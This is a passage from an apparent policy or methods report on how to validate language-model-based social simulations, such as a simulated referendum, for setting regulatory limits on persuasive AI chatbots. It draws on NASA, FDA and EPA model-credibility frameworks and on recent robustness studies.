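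A simulated population that matches the real one in both average and variation may still be the "right answer for the wrong reason", especially if the builder used similar statistics to create the simulated people. Pathmanathan and colleagues therefore want population-level validation to support tests of a simulation's parts, not replace them.

**Emergent behaviour** is a known phenomenon that a model reproduces even though nobody specified it in advance or wrote it into the equations. *Simulating cardiac fluid dynamics in the human heart* gives the Frank–Starling response as an example. The simulated heart, like a real one, pumps more blood when more flows in. In a rule-based social simulation, anyone can read the rules and confirm that none of them specifies that voters split into hostile camps. If voters simulated by a language model split this way, the model may only be reproducing descriptions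 of polarisation from its training text, so it is hard to argue that nobody specified the split in advance.

**Plausibility** refers to the reasons for choosing the model's equations, assumptions and inputs. RegDesk, which sells regulatory software, gives the example of an artificial joint, where the known properties of the implant material support the model. *Validation and Trustworthiness of Multiscale Models of Cardiac Electrophysiology* groups assumptions with parameter values, because sound equations deserve little confidence if nobody trusts the numbers in them. For the circle of ten, plausibility requires evidence that people follow their neighbours and of how many neighbours it takes. Sounding lifelike is not enough to make a simulated person plausible in this sense.

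### Believability and survey averages

It takes some judgement to place the evidence that social simulations offer on these two schemes. The last column assumes that reviewers have already accepted the design:

| Evidence | Closest FDA category | What it could earn on NASA's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Believability ratings | None | Nothing beyond level 1 |
| Matching survey averages | Population statistics, or calibration if the builder tuned to the survey | 2 for opinions at one moment |
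| Predicting individual responses | In vivo | 2 for single responses |
| Reproducing past experiments | Population statistics | 2 for effects on individuals |
| Matching several patterns at once | Population statistics or emergent behaviour | 2 for a whole society, if the patterns come from a similar one |
| Forecasting unknown outcomes | Population statistics | 2 to 4, depending on the society observed |

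A review by Larooij and Törnberg in April 2025 found that recent evaluations of simulated populations rely on some version of a believability test, according to Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*. Typically, people read the agents' dialogue and judge whether a human produced it. The review also found that a number of studies ignored established work on simulation or lacked operational validity, meaning a demonstrated ability to reproduce what real people do.

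Language models now do very well on Turing tests. Taillandier and colleagues cite a three-party test by Jones and Bergen (2026), in which a judge converses with a person and a program and decides which is the person. Judges chose Llama-3.1 as the human 56% of the time and GPT-4.5 73%. A perfect imitation would score 50%, because judges could only guess. Judges picked GPT-4.5 more often than the actual person, so a higher score doesn't mean a closer resemblance. The experiment also didn't measure whether the programs would change their minds when a person would.

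Survey averages are a better benchmark because they come from real people's answers. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 prominent studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared their simulated people with some kind of human data, and all 14 checked averages. The averages matched in seven studies, partly matched in five and differed in two. Only nine studies checked how much the simulated people varied, and seven of those found less variation than among real people.

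One of the studies used a game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 reproduced the popular human guesses of 33, 50 and 66, but far fewer of the guesses in between. Wu and colleagues attribute this narrowness to training that rewards common expressions over rare ones, which produces what they call an "average persona".

Simulated answers that vary too little can distort conclusions even when their averages are accurate. Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 the profiles of thousands of real survey respondents and reported that it reproduced links between demographics, attitudes and votes. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) then compared ChatGPT's answers with the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. Wu and colleagues recount that the averages were close, but ChatGPT's answers varied much less than the real ones. Statistical analyses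 of the simulated answers sometimes led to the opposite conclusions from the real survey, and the same prompt gave different distributions of answers at different times.

A survey average also describes opinion at one moment, while a threshold depends on how opinion changes. If a chatbot raises real support from 50% to 52%, a simulation that goes from 44% to 46% correctly estimates the chatbot's effect of two percentage points, even though both of its averages are wrong.

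### Predicting individuals and repeating experiments

In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could predict what a particular person would write. They collected replies to posts on X in English and German, and comments on a news site in Luxembourgish. For each of 650 test users per language, a model received up to 29 of the user's earlier replies, a short profile inferred from them, or both, and then predicted the next reply. They tested three models with 8 billion parameters each, before and after training them on replies from 3,800 other users per language, and ran each version five times.

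They measured the difference in meaning between predicted and real replies on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 when it had both the profile and the earlier replies:

| Language | Before extra training | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.420 | 0.397 |
| German | 0.509 | 0.504 |
| Luxembourgish | 0.579 | 0.605 |

Extra training helped a little in English, made almost no difference in German, and made the Luxembourgish replies worse in meaning but more authentic in appearance. Before the training, another of the models, Ministral, wrote Luxembourgish comments about three times as long as the real ones. Afterwards its comments were only 8% too long, but they were further from what the users meant. A reader judging believability could easily have preferred the later comments.

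A good score doesn't always mean the model knows the user, either. When someone posted about a father's death, the trained Llama's condolences were close to the real reply (0.16), but almost anyone might have written them, so the researchers included a control in which the model knew nothing about the user. When someone else complained about a pointless meeting, the real user joked in sympathy, while the trained model replied that the poster should be grateful to have a job (0.58).

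Earlier replies were consistently more informative than written profiles, and after the extra training the profiles became redundant. Simulated electorates built from descriptions such as "a conservative nurse aged 45" therefore rely on the weaker kind of information. The models were small, and stronger ones may score better. But even a perfect score would only cover what people write in reply to a post, which is an unreliable sign of persuasion because people often argue with a message that later changes their minds, or agree politely with one that doesn't.

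Individual accuracy is also a poor guide to the accuracy of a total unless the direction of the errors is known. Suppose a simulation predicts 95 of every 100 votes correctly. If all five errors count opponents as supporters, simulated support is 5 points too high, more than twice the 2-point limit in the referendum example. Another simulation might get 15 supporters and 15 opponents wrong in every 100 people. Its total would be exact because the errors cancel, even though it is right about only 70 of them.

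Repeating a past experiment on simulated people comes closer to testing persuasion, because it can measure a response to a treatment. Game experiments show how unstable the results can be. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose each round whether to cooperate, and each gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. Wu and colleagues compared two studies from 2025. Fontana and colleagues found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated far more than people do, and forgave partners who betrayed them, even when those partners did so in up to 30% of rounds. Akata and colleagues found language models that never cooperated again after a betrayal. The two studies used different games, prompts and model versions, and Fontana and colleagues also found Llama 3 much more exploitative than Llama 2. A validation result therefore applies only to the model version and prompts that were tested.

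Medical researchers have gone further in comparing simulated treatment effects with real ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe VICTRE, a simulated trial of two kinds of breast imaging with 2,986 simulated patients. VICTRE's researchers calculated how much better one kind was than the other at revealing lesions, then compared the mean and standard deviation of that difference with results from a trial in real patients. Similarly, the builder of a social simulation could give simulated people the messages used in published persuasion trials and compare the shifts in opinion.

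The builder would have to compare the size of the shifts as well as their order. If three chatbots shift real opinion by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points and simulated opinion by 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is perfect. That is enough to identify the most persuasive chatbot, but every simulated shift is twice the real one, so the simulation can't support a limit in percentage points.

### Several patterns and unknown outcomes

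Different rules can produce the same total, a problem that modellers call equifinality. If support for a measure rises by 6 points, the chatbot may have persuaded all the converts directly, or it may have persuaded a third of them, who then persuaded their friends. In the first case *k* is 1, and in the second it is 3.

Pattern-oriented modelling, an established method for agent-based models, deals with this by requiring a simulation to match several patterns at once, at different scales. If friends spread the opinion, converts should cluster among people who know each other, and support should keep rising for a while after people stop using the chatbot. A simulation that matches the total, the clusters and the delay has passed three tests. Taillandier and colleagues warn that the method is less effective for populations simulated with language models. A modeller can replace a written rule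 that doesn't fit the patterns, but can't inspect the rule inside a language model, so a badly flawed rule may go on producing reasonable totals.

Forecasts made before anyone knows the outcome are the hardest evidence to fake, but a few correct ones are still weak evidence. Someone who predicts ten referendums by tossing a coin has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right.

### From accurate people to an accurate society

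Zhao and colleagues found that papers often support claims about a whole simulated society with evidence that its individual agents work. Threshold models, which Mark Granovetter introduced to sociology in 1978, show why this is a mistake.

Imagine 100 people, each of whom will support a measure once a certain number of others do. One person needs nobody else, because the chatbot's argument is enough. The next needs one other supporter, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person brings in the second, those two bring in the third, and eventually everyone supports the measure. Two simulations of these people come very close in different ways:

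| Population | Supporters each person needs | Average | Final support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0, 1, 2, 3, … 99 | 49.5 | 100 |
| Simulation A | 0, 2, 2, 3, … 99 | 49.51 | 1 |
| Simulation B | 49.5 for everyone | 49.5 | 0 |

Simulation A reproduces 99 people exactly and is off by one in the number of supporters the remaining person needs to see before joining. It would pass almost any test of individual agents, but nobody follows the first convert. Simulation B gives every agent the correct average value, like an extreme case of the "average persona", and nobody converts.

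Real populations are probably less fragile than this chain, and some patterns appear even when the simulated agents are crude. Wu and colleagues point to a simulated population in which segregated neighbourhoods emerged, as in Thomas Schelling's classic model, even though the agents were fairly alike. A simulation's builder has to find out whether *k* is as robust as that segregation pattern or as fragile as the chain of 100.

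Taillandier and colleagues propose ways to do this but haven't yet tried them. One is to corrupt a small share of the agents' memories and measure how much the society's path changes. If corrupting twice as many memories more than doubles the change, small errors in the agents are growing as they spread. Another is to replace the agents with simple ones that ignore each other but make each choice as often as the originals did. If the result for the society stays the same, the conversations contributed nothing that the test could detect, and the builder shouldn't credit them with producing *k*.

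They also propose an index of how much the agents' opinions converge, which is one minus the ratio of the current variance of opinion to the starting variance. If the variance falls from 4 to 1, the index is 0.75. Convergence is an error only if real people don't converge as much, so the builder needs a survey that questions the same people repeatedly. The index is useful because agents that all drift towards the language model's default opinion give very stable results, so a builder who checks only for instability will miss the problem.

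### Bounded claims, plausible mechanisms and useful accuracy

Given these results, researchers disagree about what simulated populations are good for. Wu and colleagues would limit the claims, so that if the averages match but the agents vary too little, a researcher may describe broad patterns in the group but should be wary of exact proportions and shouldn't interpret any one agent's story. If the averages are wrong too, the simulation may be of no use for learning about real people. Of the 21 studies, 18 already kept to broad patterns. But only four of the nine studies whose questions depended most on variation between people checked both average and variation.

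Zhao and colleagues ask for a plausible mechanism, meaning an account of which parts of the simulation correspond to which real-world causes. A simulation that reproduces past opinion without representing its causes can't be trusted to show what a new intervention would do. Similarly, a barometer predicts rain, but holding its needle still doesn't prevent rain. For interventions that researchers have tested or can test, Zhao and colleagues accept that comparing the simulation's results with the actual outcomes may be enough.

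Training the language model until its agents vary as much as real people would remove Wu and colleagues' main objection to numerical claims. Zhao and colleagues would still object, because a simulation can match the whole distribution of opinions for reasons that have nothing to do with how people form them.

Anthis and colleagues (2025), cited by Wu and colleagues, are more optimistic. They call simulation with language models a "promising research method" that could avoid much of the cost and difficulty of recruiting people, if researchers manage problems such as bias and lack of diversity. Wu and colleagues also cite Ashery and colleagues (2025), who found that groups of language models developed shared conventions and collective biases that nobody had programmed. By contrast, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that language models consistently failed to reproduce the distribution of human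 choices in economic games.

The optimists' case is good for uses such as choosing the next experiment, where people will soon check the answer. A regulator setting a threshold for an unreleased chatbot wants an exact number about a new intervention, so the objections from Wu and colleagues and from Zhao and colleagues both apply in full, and the low cost of simulation doesn't resolve either one.

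### Comparators for society-wide persuasion

To validate *k*, researchers have to observe people who talk to each other while some or all of them use a persuasive chatbot. Several comparators could provide at least part of this. The levels are judgements based on NASA's definitions:

| Comparator | What researchers would observe | Highest level for *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Trial on separate individuals | The direct effect, *e*, but no society | 1 |
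| Discussion groups in which only some members use the chatbot | How far a change of mind passes to others | 2 |
| The past arrival of another medium, region by region | A whole society's response to different persuasion | 2 |
| Towns assigned at random to get the chatbot | Direct and passed-on effects together | 3 |
| Staged release before local elections | Ordinary use in real campaigns | 3 |
| National campaigns after general release | The effect that the threshold is meant to limit | 4, after many campaigns |

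A trial on individuals leaves *k* at level 1, no matter how many people take part. Discussion groups add conversation but not news coverage or rival campaigns. The arrival of an earlier medium includes both, but that medium may persuade people differently than AI does, and a language model's training data probably includes accounts of what happened.

A company could realistically release the chatbot in stages, but it might start with the regions most eager for it, where opinions could already be changing for other reasons. Choosing the order at random would solve this. National campaigns come too late to set the first threshold. One referendum also provides only one validation point, while level 4 requires points across the whole operating range, from dull campaigns to bitter ones.

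Randomly assigning towns is the most promising option before a general release, but a trial that might change a real vote is hard to justify. Researchers could instead have the chatbot argue about something harmless, such as the design of a new park. But people may care less about a park than about a referendum, which could make them easier to persuade or less inclined to discuss it. The safer topic would probably lower the grade to 2.

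The trial would also have to be very large. Suppose *e* is 1 point and the change in opinion varies between towns with a standard deviation of 3 points, including polling error. With 72 towns in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 1 point. If opinion shifts by 1.8 points more in towns with the chatbot, *k* could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.8. Simulations with *k* at 1 and at 2.5 would both fall within that range and pass NASA's minimum test of a favourable comparison. Yet with a limit of 2 points, the first gives a threshold of 2 points and the second a threshold of 0.8. Halving the margin of error would take 288 towns in each group, and friendships between towns would still spread some of the chatbot's effect to towns without it.

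## Using a simulation beyond the conditions in which it was tested

A match with real data supports a simulation only under conditions like those in which researchers collected the data. NASA gives the example of someone who times a drive on a few sunny days and so learns nothing about the effect of rain. A regulator setting a threshold for future AI systems has a similar problem, because the available evidence comes from weaker systems with fewer users.

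### The tested region and the region of use

Suppose researchers have compared the referendum simulation with real towns where 5% to 20% of adults used a chatbot, and the chatbots shifted their users' opinions by 0.2 to 1 point. If the simulation matched throughout, these ranges are its domain of validation. The regulator wants a threshold for chatbots that might shift opinions by up to 3 points and that up to 60% of adults might use. These wider ranges are the domain of operation, meaning the conditions that the real system will encounter. On a chart of persuasive strength against share of users, the domain of validation covers about 8% of the domain of operation.

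Listing the tested ranges of chatbot strength and adoption separately can make the domain of validation look bigger than it is. Researchers might have observed a weak chatbot that 60% of adults use and a strong one that only 5% use. The regulator's worst case, a strong chatbot that 60% of adults use, would then fall within both ranges even though nobody has observed that combination.

Outside the tested region, rules that fit the data equally well can give very different answers. Let *u* be the share of adults who use the chatbot. Under a steady rule, each person the chatbot persuades brings along one other, so *k* = 2*u*. Under a reinforcing rule, converts become more persuasive as they become more common, and *k* = 1.6*u* + 2*u*². Under a suspicion rule, people grow warier as use spreads, and *k* = 2.4*u* − 2*u*². These are the population-wide shifts, in points, for a chatbot with an individual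 effect of 1 point:

| Share using the chatbot | Steady | Reinforcing | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (tested) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 20% (tested) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 60% (untested) | 1.20 | 1.68 | 0.72 |

Between 5% and 20%, the three rules differ by at most 0.04 points, far too little for a survey to detect. At 60%, a limit of 2 points gives a threshold of 1.7 points under the steady rule, 1.2 under the reinforcing rule and 2.8 under the suspicion rule.

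A threshold for a more capable system lies, almost by definition, outside the conditions in which the simulation was tested. The threshold has to take effect before a system strong enough to do the harm reaches the public, so researchers will not yet have observed how such a system affects a society. The main exception is a deliberate trial on a harmless topic, but that topic differs from the one that worries the regulator.

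The program itself gives no sign that anyone has left the tested region. NASA distinguishes the domain of validation from a model's limits, the widest range of inputs for which it works at all. A simulation whose limits include 3 points and 60% will return a number that looks like any other. NASA therefore requires a warning on such results, stating which limit the user exceeded, by how much, and with what consequences. For the referendum simulation under the steady rule, it might read:

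> This result is outside the range in which the simulation was tested. It assumes chatbots that shift opinion by 3 points and that 60% of adults use, but researchers have tested the simulation only up to 1 point and 20%. The true shift could be 40% higher or lower than shown, and the error could be larger if people respond in ways we have not considered.

The 40% comes from comparing the three rules. A team that had built only one rule would have no basis for the figure and should write "unknown".

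### NASA's levels for use assessment

NASA grades how well a proposed use fits what the model has been through before. The examples in the last column are illustrative:

| Level | Requirement | Referendum simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's type, purpose and assumptions suit the use, and it gives the outputs needed; the use may be new | It includes friends and rival campaigns, but nobody has set a threshold with it |
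| 2 | The use is within the model's limits and differs moderately from earlier ones | The regulator has used it to compare safeguards for a similar chatbot |
| 3 | The use is within the domain of verification and differs in minor ways from earlier ones | The regulator used it for last year's threshold, and tests show that it calculates correctly at 60% use |
| 4 | The use is within the domain of validation and nearly identical to earlier ones | The new chatbot is no stronger or more popular than those in the validation data |

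Only level 4 requires the simulation to be used within its domain of validation. For level 3, it is enough to stay within the domain of verification, the range in which the program calculates correctly, whether or not people behave as it predicts. A regulator could therefore extrapolate beyond the domain of validation every year, and the grade would rise from 1 to 3 as the practice became familiar.

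NASA values a model's earlier uses because they show whether it has been useful for similar decisions. But a threshold that keeps a chatbot off the market produces no data on what the chatbot would have done. Before counting an earlier threshold as a successful use, the assessor should ask what anyone observed afterwards.

### Applicability assessment

Under V&V 40, the assessor judges the applicability of the validation evidence, meaning its relevance to the context of use. *Applicability Analysis of Validation Evidence for Biomedical Computational Models* (Pathmanathan, Gray et al., 2017) presents a systematic method for making this judgement. It is often needed in medicine, where ethical, technical or financial constraints may rule out testing a model's predictions directly in patients.

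The assessor describes every source of validation evidence, picks one as the primary source, and lists the relevant differences between the real settings of the tests and of use, then has to justify or test each difference. Pathmanathan and colleagues illustrate the method with a model of an implant that heats up during an MRI scan. The primary evidence comes from experiments with the new device in a phantom, an artificial stand-in for the body. Animal experiments with an earlier version of the device, past validation of similar models and published work on simulated human anatomy provide further support. The differences include the change from a phantom to men and women of various ages and builds, the path of the device's lead through the body, and the use of a whole scanner instead of only its radio-frequency coil.

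For the referendum simulation, suppose the primary evidence is a trial in which a chatbot argued about the design of a park in randomly chosen towns. The list might look like this:

| Difference | In the trial | In use | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | A park | A national referendum | Test on a more divisive local issue |
| Persuasive strength | 1 point | 3 points | Test in discussion groups whether people repeat the stronger chatbot's arguments more often |
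| Share of users | 20% | 60% | Test in a few towns with free access |
| Opposition | None | Rival campaigns with chatbots of their own | Test with two opposing chatbots |
| Duration | Four weeks | Eight weeks | Justify, if opinions had stopped moving by the fourth week |
| Publicity | Little | National news about AI manipulation | Leave open and widen the range for *k* |

This is more useful than a general statement that the trial was "broadly representative", because a critic can dispute each line. The regulator can also see from it which experiment to pay for next.

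The method covers only differences that somebody thinks of, and an assessor could justify each difference separately even when several together would change the result. For example, a longer campaign might barely change the result when the chatbot has no opponents, but change it a lot when two chatbots spend eight weeks learning to counter each other. The assessor should therefore also test the most likely combinations of differences.

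### Three sources of uncertainty

A range around a simulation's result can reflect random variation between runs, uncertain parameters, uncertain model structure, or a mix of these. People who see only the range can't tell which of these it includes.

Suppose a team runs the steady rule 100 times at 60% use. The average *k* is 1.20, and the runs have a standard deviation of 0.10 because chance determines who meets whom. The 95% margin of error on the average is only 0.02. But the surveys behind the rule leave its strength uncertain by a quarter in either direction, and the reinforcing and suspicion rules fit the data equally well. With a limit of 2 points, the results are:

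| Uncertainty included | Range for *k* | Range for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation in the average | 1.18 to 1.22 | 1.64 to 1.69 points |
| Parameters under the steady rule | 0.90 to 1.50 | 1.33 to 2.22 points |
| Parameters and all three rules | 0.54 to 2.10 | 0.95 to 3.70 points |

The full range for *k* is 39 times as wide as the range for random variation. If the team ran the program 10,000 times instead of 100, the range for random variation would shrink to a tenth of its width and the other two would stay the same. A cautious regulator who saw only the range for random variation would set the threshold at 1.64 points and approve a chatbot with an individual effect of 1.5. If *k* is 2.10, that chatbot would shift national opinion by more than 3 points.

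Misclassifying the uncertainty can hide it just as well. A team might pick one of the three rules at random for each of 300 runs. The average would still be about 1.20, with a margin of error of 0.05, and the team could say that it had included all three. But a real population doesn't change rules from one run to the next. If the suspicion rule is correct, *k* is near 0.72, and including two wrong rules in the average doesn't bring the estimate closer to that value. NASA warns against calling uncertainty random too readily, since treating lack of knowledge as chance can produce "very misleading results".

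NASA's levels for uncertainty reward teams that keep these sources apart:

| Level | Requirement | Referendum simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The team identifies sources of uncertainty in the inputs and describes them in words | A note says that the effect of friends is "very uncertain" |
| 2 | The team identifies, quantifies and correctly classifies most sources, and uses a simple method to see how they affect the results | The team gives each setting a range and runs the extremes |
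| 3 | The team gives numerical uncertainties for most results after including all known sources | The team samples all the settings together under each of the three rules |
| 4 | The team analyses the uncertainty of every result statistically, using a rigorous and validated method | The team also shows how much each source adds to the range for *k*, and has checked the method on cases with known answers |

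Because level 3 includes the word "known," a team that never thought of the suspicion rule could honestly earn a 3 with a range that leaves it out. Reviewers from outside the team can help catch such omissions, especially reviewers who would have built the simulation differently.

NASA's reporting rule is easier to satisfy than these levels. It requires anyone presenting results to a decision-maker to include a numerical estimate of the uncertainty, a description of it in words, or a clear statement that neither is available. The last option is honest, but it gives a regulator no basis for setting a numerical threshold.

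### Robustness of results

The levels for robustness depend on how thoroughly a team has found out which inputs change the results. A simulation can be extremely sensitive and still score 4, as long as the team has measured the sensitivity. Suppose the referendum simulation has 40 settings. NASA's suggested percentages then give these requirements:

| Level | Requirement | Referendum simulation |
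|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensitivity estimated by analogy with similar problems | The team cites tests of another opinion simulation |
| 2 | Measured for a few inputs; combinations unknown | Up to 7 settings |
| 3 | Measured for many inputs, including many of the most sensitive, and for some combinations | 8 to 20 settings |
| 4 | Measured for most inputs, including most or all of the most sensitive, and for many combinations | At least 21 settings |

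When a language model plays the people in a simulation, there is no complete list of settings, so no one can calculate what percentage of them has been tested. The inputs also include the order of sentences in a description, the layout of the page and the choice between "backs" and "supports", and someone has to decide which of these to test.

### The call for robustness audits

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed how much such details can matter. They had language models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate with or betray the other. The researchers described the players as strategic and keen to maximise their payoff, formatted this description as a plain paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times.

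When both players were GPT-5.2, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted list than with the plain paragraph. The effect of the layout depended heavily on the language model:

| Language model | Gap in cooperation between layouts |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | about 1 point |

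A team that audited only the DeepSeek model would have concluded that layout was irrelevant. Other changes had less effect. Moral language in the instructions increased cooperation, while different ways of showing players the game's history mostly changed the cooperation rate by less than 10 points.

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues simulated 100 people discussing AI regulation on a social network and measured how much of the interaction was between people on the same side. Linking like-minded people slightly more often in the starting network raised this share from 46% to 54%, which turned a mostly mixed conversation into a mostly divided one. Showing people ten posts at a time instead of five raised it from 54% to 57%. Changing how much the simulated people remembered, or how often they were active, made no significant difference.

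Ye and colleagues interpret these results according to what they changed. Real networks vary in how closely they link like-minded people, so sensitivity to the network shows where a conclusion applies. Writing a real person's personality as a list would not make them cooperate less, so if the layout changes the result, the result depends on the implementation.

The experiments show that a regulator can't assume an influence simulation is stable, and that an audit of one language model may not hold for the next. They don't measure *k*, because one is a two-player game and in the other the researchers fixed everyone's opinions so that nobody could be persuaded.

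The paper proposes a checklist, TRAILS, which covers eight kinds of design choice, such as the language model, the agents' memory and the network, and five ways of presenting the same content, such as layout, wording and the order of instructions. Researchers state their claim, choose which changes to make, write down in advance what results would show that the claim still holds, and report what they find. They then classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive. The audit should be strictest for claims about policy, which would include any threshold.

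Ye and colleagues accept the possible objection that all research methods are sensitive to something, but reply that other fields have developed procedures for dealing with it. They answer the objection that simulated people can't provide evidence about real ones by saying that researchers already use them to test policies, and that claims which survive an audit deserve more weight than those that don't. This is true but limited, because an audit measures stability and not accuracy, so simulated voters who ignored everything they read would get a perfect score.

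### Which design choices matter most

*The Silicon Society Cookbook* (Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues, 2026) varied seven design choices together across 595 runs of a simulated social network with 64 to 4,096 members. The choice of language model mattered most, but it explained only about 9% of the variation in how far the network moved towards consensus. Some choices had additive effects, while the effects of others depended on the language model or the size of the network.

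The researchers also trained one language model further on social media posts, and its agents then changed their opinions nearly four times as often as before. If the same happened in an influence simulation, further training of the agents' model could alter *k* more than any property of the chatbot under assessment.

In some runs, the researchers gave the best-connected position in the network to a news account that pushed one side of the survey question. This had no measurable effect on anything they recorded. The same simulation might also show no effect from a chatbot that would manipulate real people. The researchers used a strict statistical test that could miss a small effect, and a run with 1,024 members covered only about 75 hours of simulated time, whereas an eight-week campaign is about 18 times as long. Before using a simulation to show that a chatbot is harmless, the simulation's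 builder should at least check that it shows an effect from a campaign known to have changed people's minds.

These experiments also suggest how much computing time a full audit would take. Suppose a team tests three versions of each of the 12 items on the TRAILS checklist other than the language model, changing one item at a time. Doing this with four language models and repeating each combination 30 times would take 4,320 runs. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues' runs took 2 to 11 hours each on a powerful graphics chip, so the audit would occupy one chip for between one and five and a half years. A large AI developer could afford this, but the audit would miss effects that appear only when two choices change together. Testing every combination would take about 64 million runs. Ye and colleagues recommend concentrating on the choices most likely to affect the claim and listing those left untested.

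### Can engineering methods justify extrapolation?

Validation alone cannot establish that a simulation is credible outside its domain of validation, because it depends on observations and nobody has any there. The steady, reinforcing and suspicion rules fit the same data, and further analysis of those data would not show which rule to believe at 60% use.

The argument would also rule out accepted engineering practice, because engineers regularly make predictions for conditions they can't test. Before a spacecraft's first mission, a model of it can score at most 3 for validation on NASA's scale, yet NASA still launches. NASA accepts that exploration and research often require using a model beyond its domain of validation, and advises teams to enlarge that domain at every opportunity.

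Engineers manage this partly by validating a model's parts. NASA recommends testing a model alongside the hardware, from the smallest assemblies upwards. Once the team trusts the model of a component, it can leave that part unchanged and look for errors elsewhere as the model grows. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe how simulated clinical trials of medical devices also consist of linked parts. One part represents the patient and another the device. Others may represent the doctor or convert a physical quantity such as stress into a medical outcome. Researchers could similarly test the parts of a social simulation that represent how people respond to a chatbot, how often they repeat its arguments, and how changes in opinion turn into votes.

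The other method is to add a margin. A factor of safety multiplies a load or divides a permitted value so that the design survives an error in the model. NASA also describes a "model uncertainty factor", an adjustment to the results based on past experience rather than data. Under the steady rule, the threshold at 60% use is 1.67 points, and a safety factor of 2 would reduce it to 0.83. The lower threshold would keep the population-wide shift below 2 points for every value of *k* in the earlier table, including 2.10.

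This reply has some merit, but it relies on theory that social scientists don't have. Engineers may treat air as a perfect gas at low speeds, but NASA warns that this assumption can fail in the heat of atmospheric entry. Engineers can anticipate the failure because they know from physics when and why it happens. No comparable theory specifies how persuasive a chatbot has to be before people start to respond to it differently.

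Parts that researchers tested separately also change when combined. A metal panel has much the same stiffness in the laboratory as on the spacecraft, but a person who talks to a chatbot alone in a trial may respond differently once all their friends use it, or once the news has reported that it manipulates people. Rival campaigns will adapt as well.

The size of a margin is also harder to choose. Engineers can base a safety factor on a long record of structures that held or broke, but there is no such record for societies exposed to persuasive AI. A fixed factor also gives poor protection when people who are persuaded go on to persuade others. Suppose each convert persuades *r* others on average, so that the total shift in opinion is *k* = 1/(1 − *r*) times the chatbot's direct effect. If *r* is 0.5, *k* is 2, and a safety factor of 2 covers any *k* up to 4, which means any *r* up to 0.75.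 If a more capable chatbot gives people arguments that are easier to repeat and *r* rises to 0.9, *k* becomes 10. With a limit of 2 points on the total shift, the original *k* and safety factor put the threshold for the direct effect at 0.5 points, but a chatbot at that threshold would now shift opinion by 5 points. A much larger factor would cover this case but would also restrict many harmless chatbots.

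A regulator could instead extend the tested region in steps. NASA allows a team to enlarge the domain of validation when new operational data confirm a prediction made outside it. Persuasive strength may jump when a developer releases a new model, but a regulator can control the share of users by capping access. It could start by allowing 5% of adults to use a chatbot with an individual effect of 3 points, compare the result with the simulation, and then raise the cap.

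Even this may not show which rule is right before the shift exceeds the limit of 2 points. At 30% use, the three rules predict population-wide shifts of 1.62, 1.80 and 1.98 points. The trial with 72 towns in each group had a margin of error of about 1 point, which is too large to distinguish between them. At 40%, two of the three rules predict a shift above the limit, so the regulator would have to test the higher shares on a harmless topic first and add the change of topic to the list of differences to justify.

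## Peer review, public record and legal challenge in environmental modelling

Environmental regulators routinely rely on predictions that nobody can test in advance. When a company applies to build a power plant, only a model can estimate how much the plant will pollute the air downwind. EPA, the US environmental regulator, depends on outside experts, public comment and, if someone sues, the courts to expose weaknesses in these models, rather than grading the models on a scale.

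### EPA's 2009 guidance

EPA's *Guidance on the Development, Evaluation, and Application of Environmental Models* (2009) consists of recommendations, and the agency still offered it on its website in March 2026. EPA's *Training Module on the Evaluation of Best Modeling Practices* repeats its definition of model evaluation, which is the process of finding out whether a model and its results are "of a sufficient quality to inform a decision". EPA recommends four main activities:

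- peer review by outside experts
- quality assurance, including checks that the data are good enough and that there are enough of them
- corroboration, which is EPA's term for comparing results with observations
- analysis of sensitivity and uncertainty

EPA wants models to be evaluated throughout their life, an idea it took partly from the National Research Council's *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007). The council, an advisory body of US scientists, divided a model's life into four stages: identifying the problem, forming a concept of the system, building the model and applying it. EPA had traditionally started evaluating at the third stage, when a wrong concept is already hard to find and even harder to fix. The hydrogeologist John Bredehoeft estimated that in 20–30% of groundwater modelling efforts, new data showed that the underlying concept was invalid. The equivalent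 for a social simulation might be assuming that opinions spread between friends when they mostly spread through the news.

The council recommended writing an evaluation plan at the start, which could be a page or two for a simple model. The plan should list who will do the evaluation, how it will be funded, and what events would make the model obsolete. For the referendum simulation, one such event might be the release of a chatbot that remembers each user's past conversations.

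The effort spent evaluating a model should be in proportion to the decision it informs. EPA's *Model Evaluation*, an archived web page, lists as factors the model's complexity, the likely impact of the decision, how far earlier evaluations still apply, and whether the model might set a precedent. NASA's and V&V 40's risk grades don't include precedent. That factor would justify close scrutiny of the first simulation that any regulator uses to set an AI influence threshold, even if few people use the chatbot in question.

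EPA's procedure produces a written argument instead of graded factor scores like those in NASA's procedure. Reviewers can therefore explain a weakness that no predefined level covers. But EPA sets no minimum standard, so a regulator under pressure can describe weak evidence too favourably, and outsiders will find it hard to compare different regulators' records.

### Evaluation or validation

The National Research Council preferred "evaluation" to "validation" because "validation" suggests a favourable result and a one-time approval. In a public dispute, each side can present a model that it calls valid, even though the models contradict each other. The change in terminology was already under way in the 1990s. An EPA white paper (1994) noted that a council report from the same year avoided the term "model validation".

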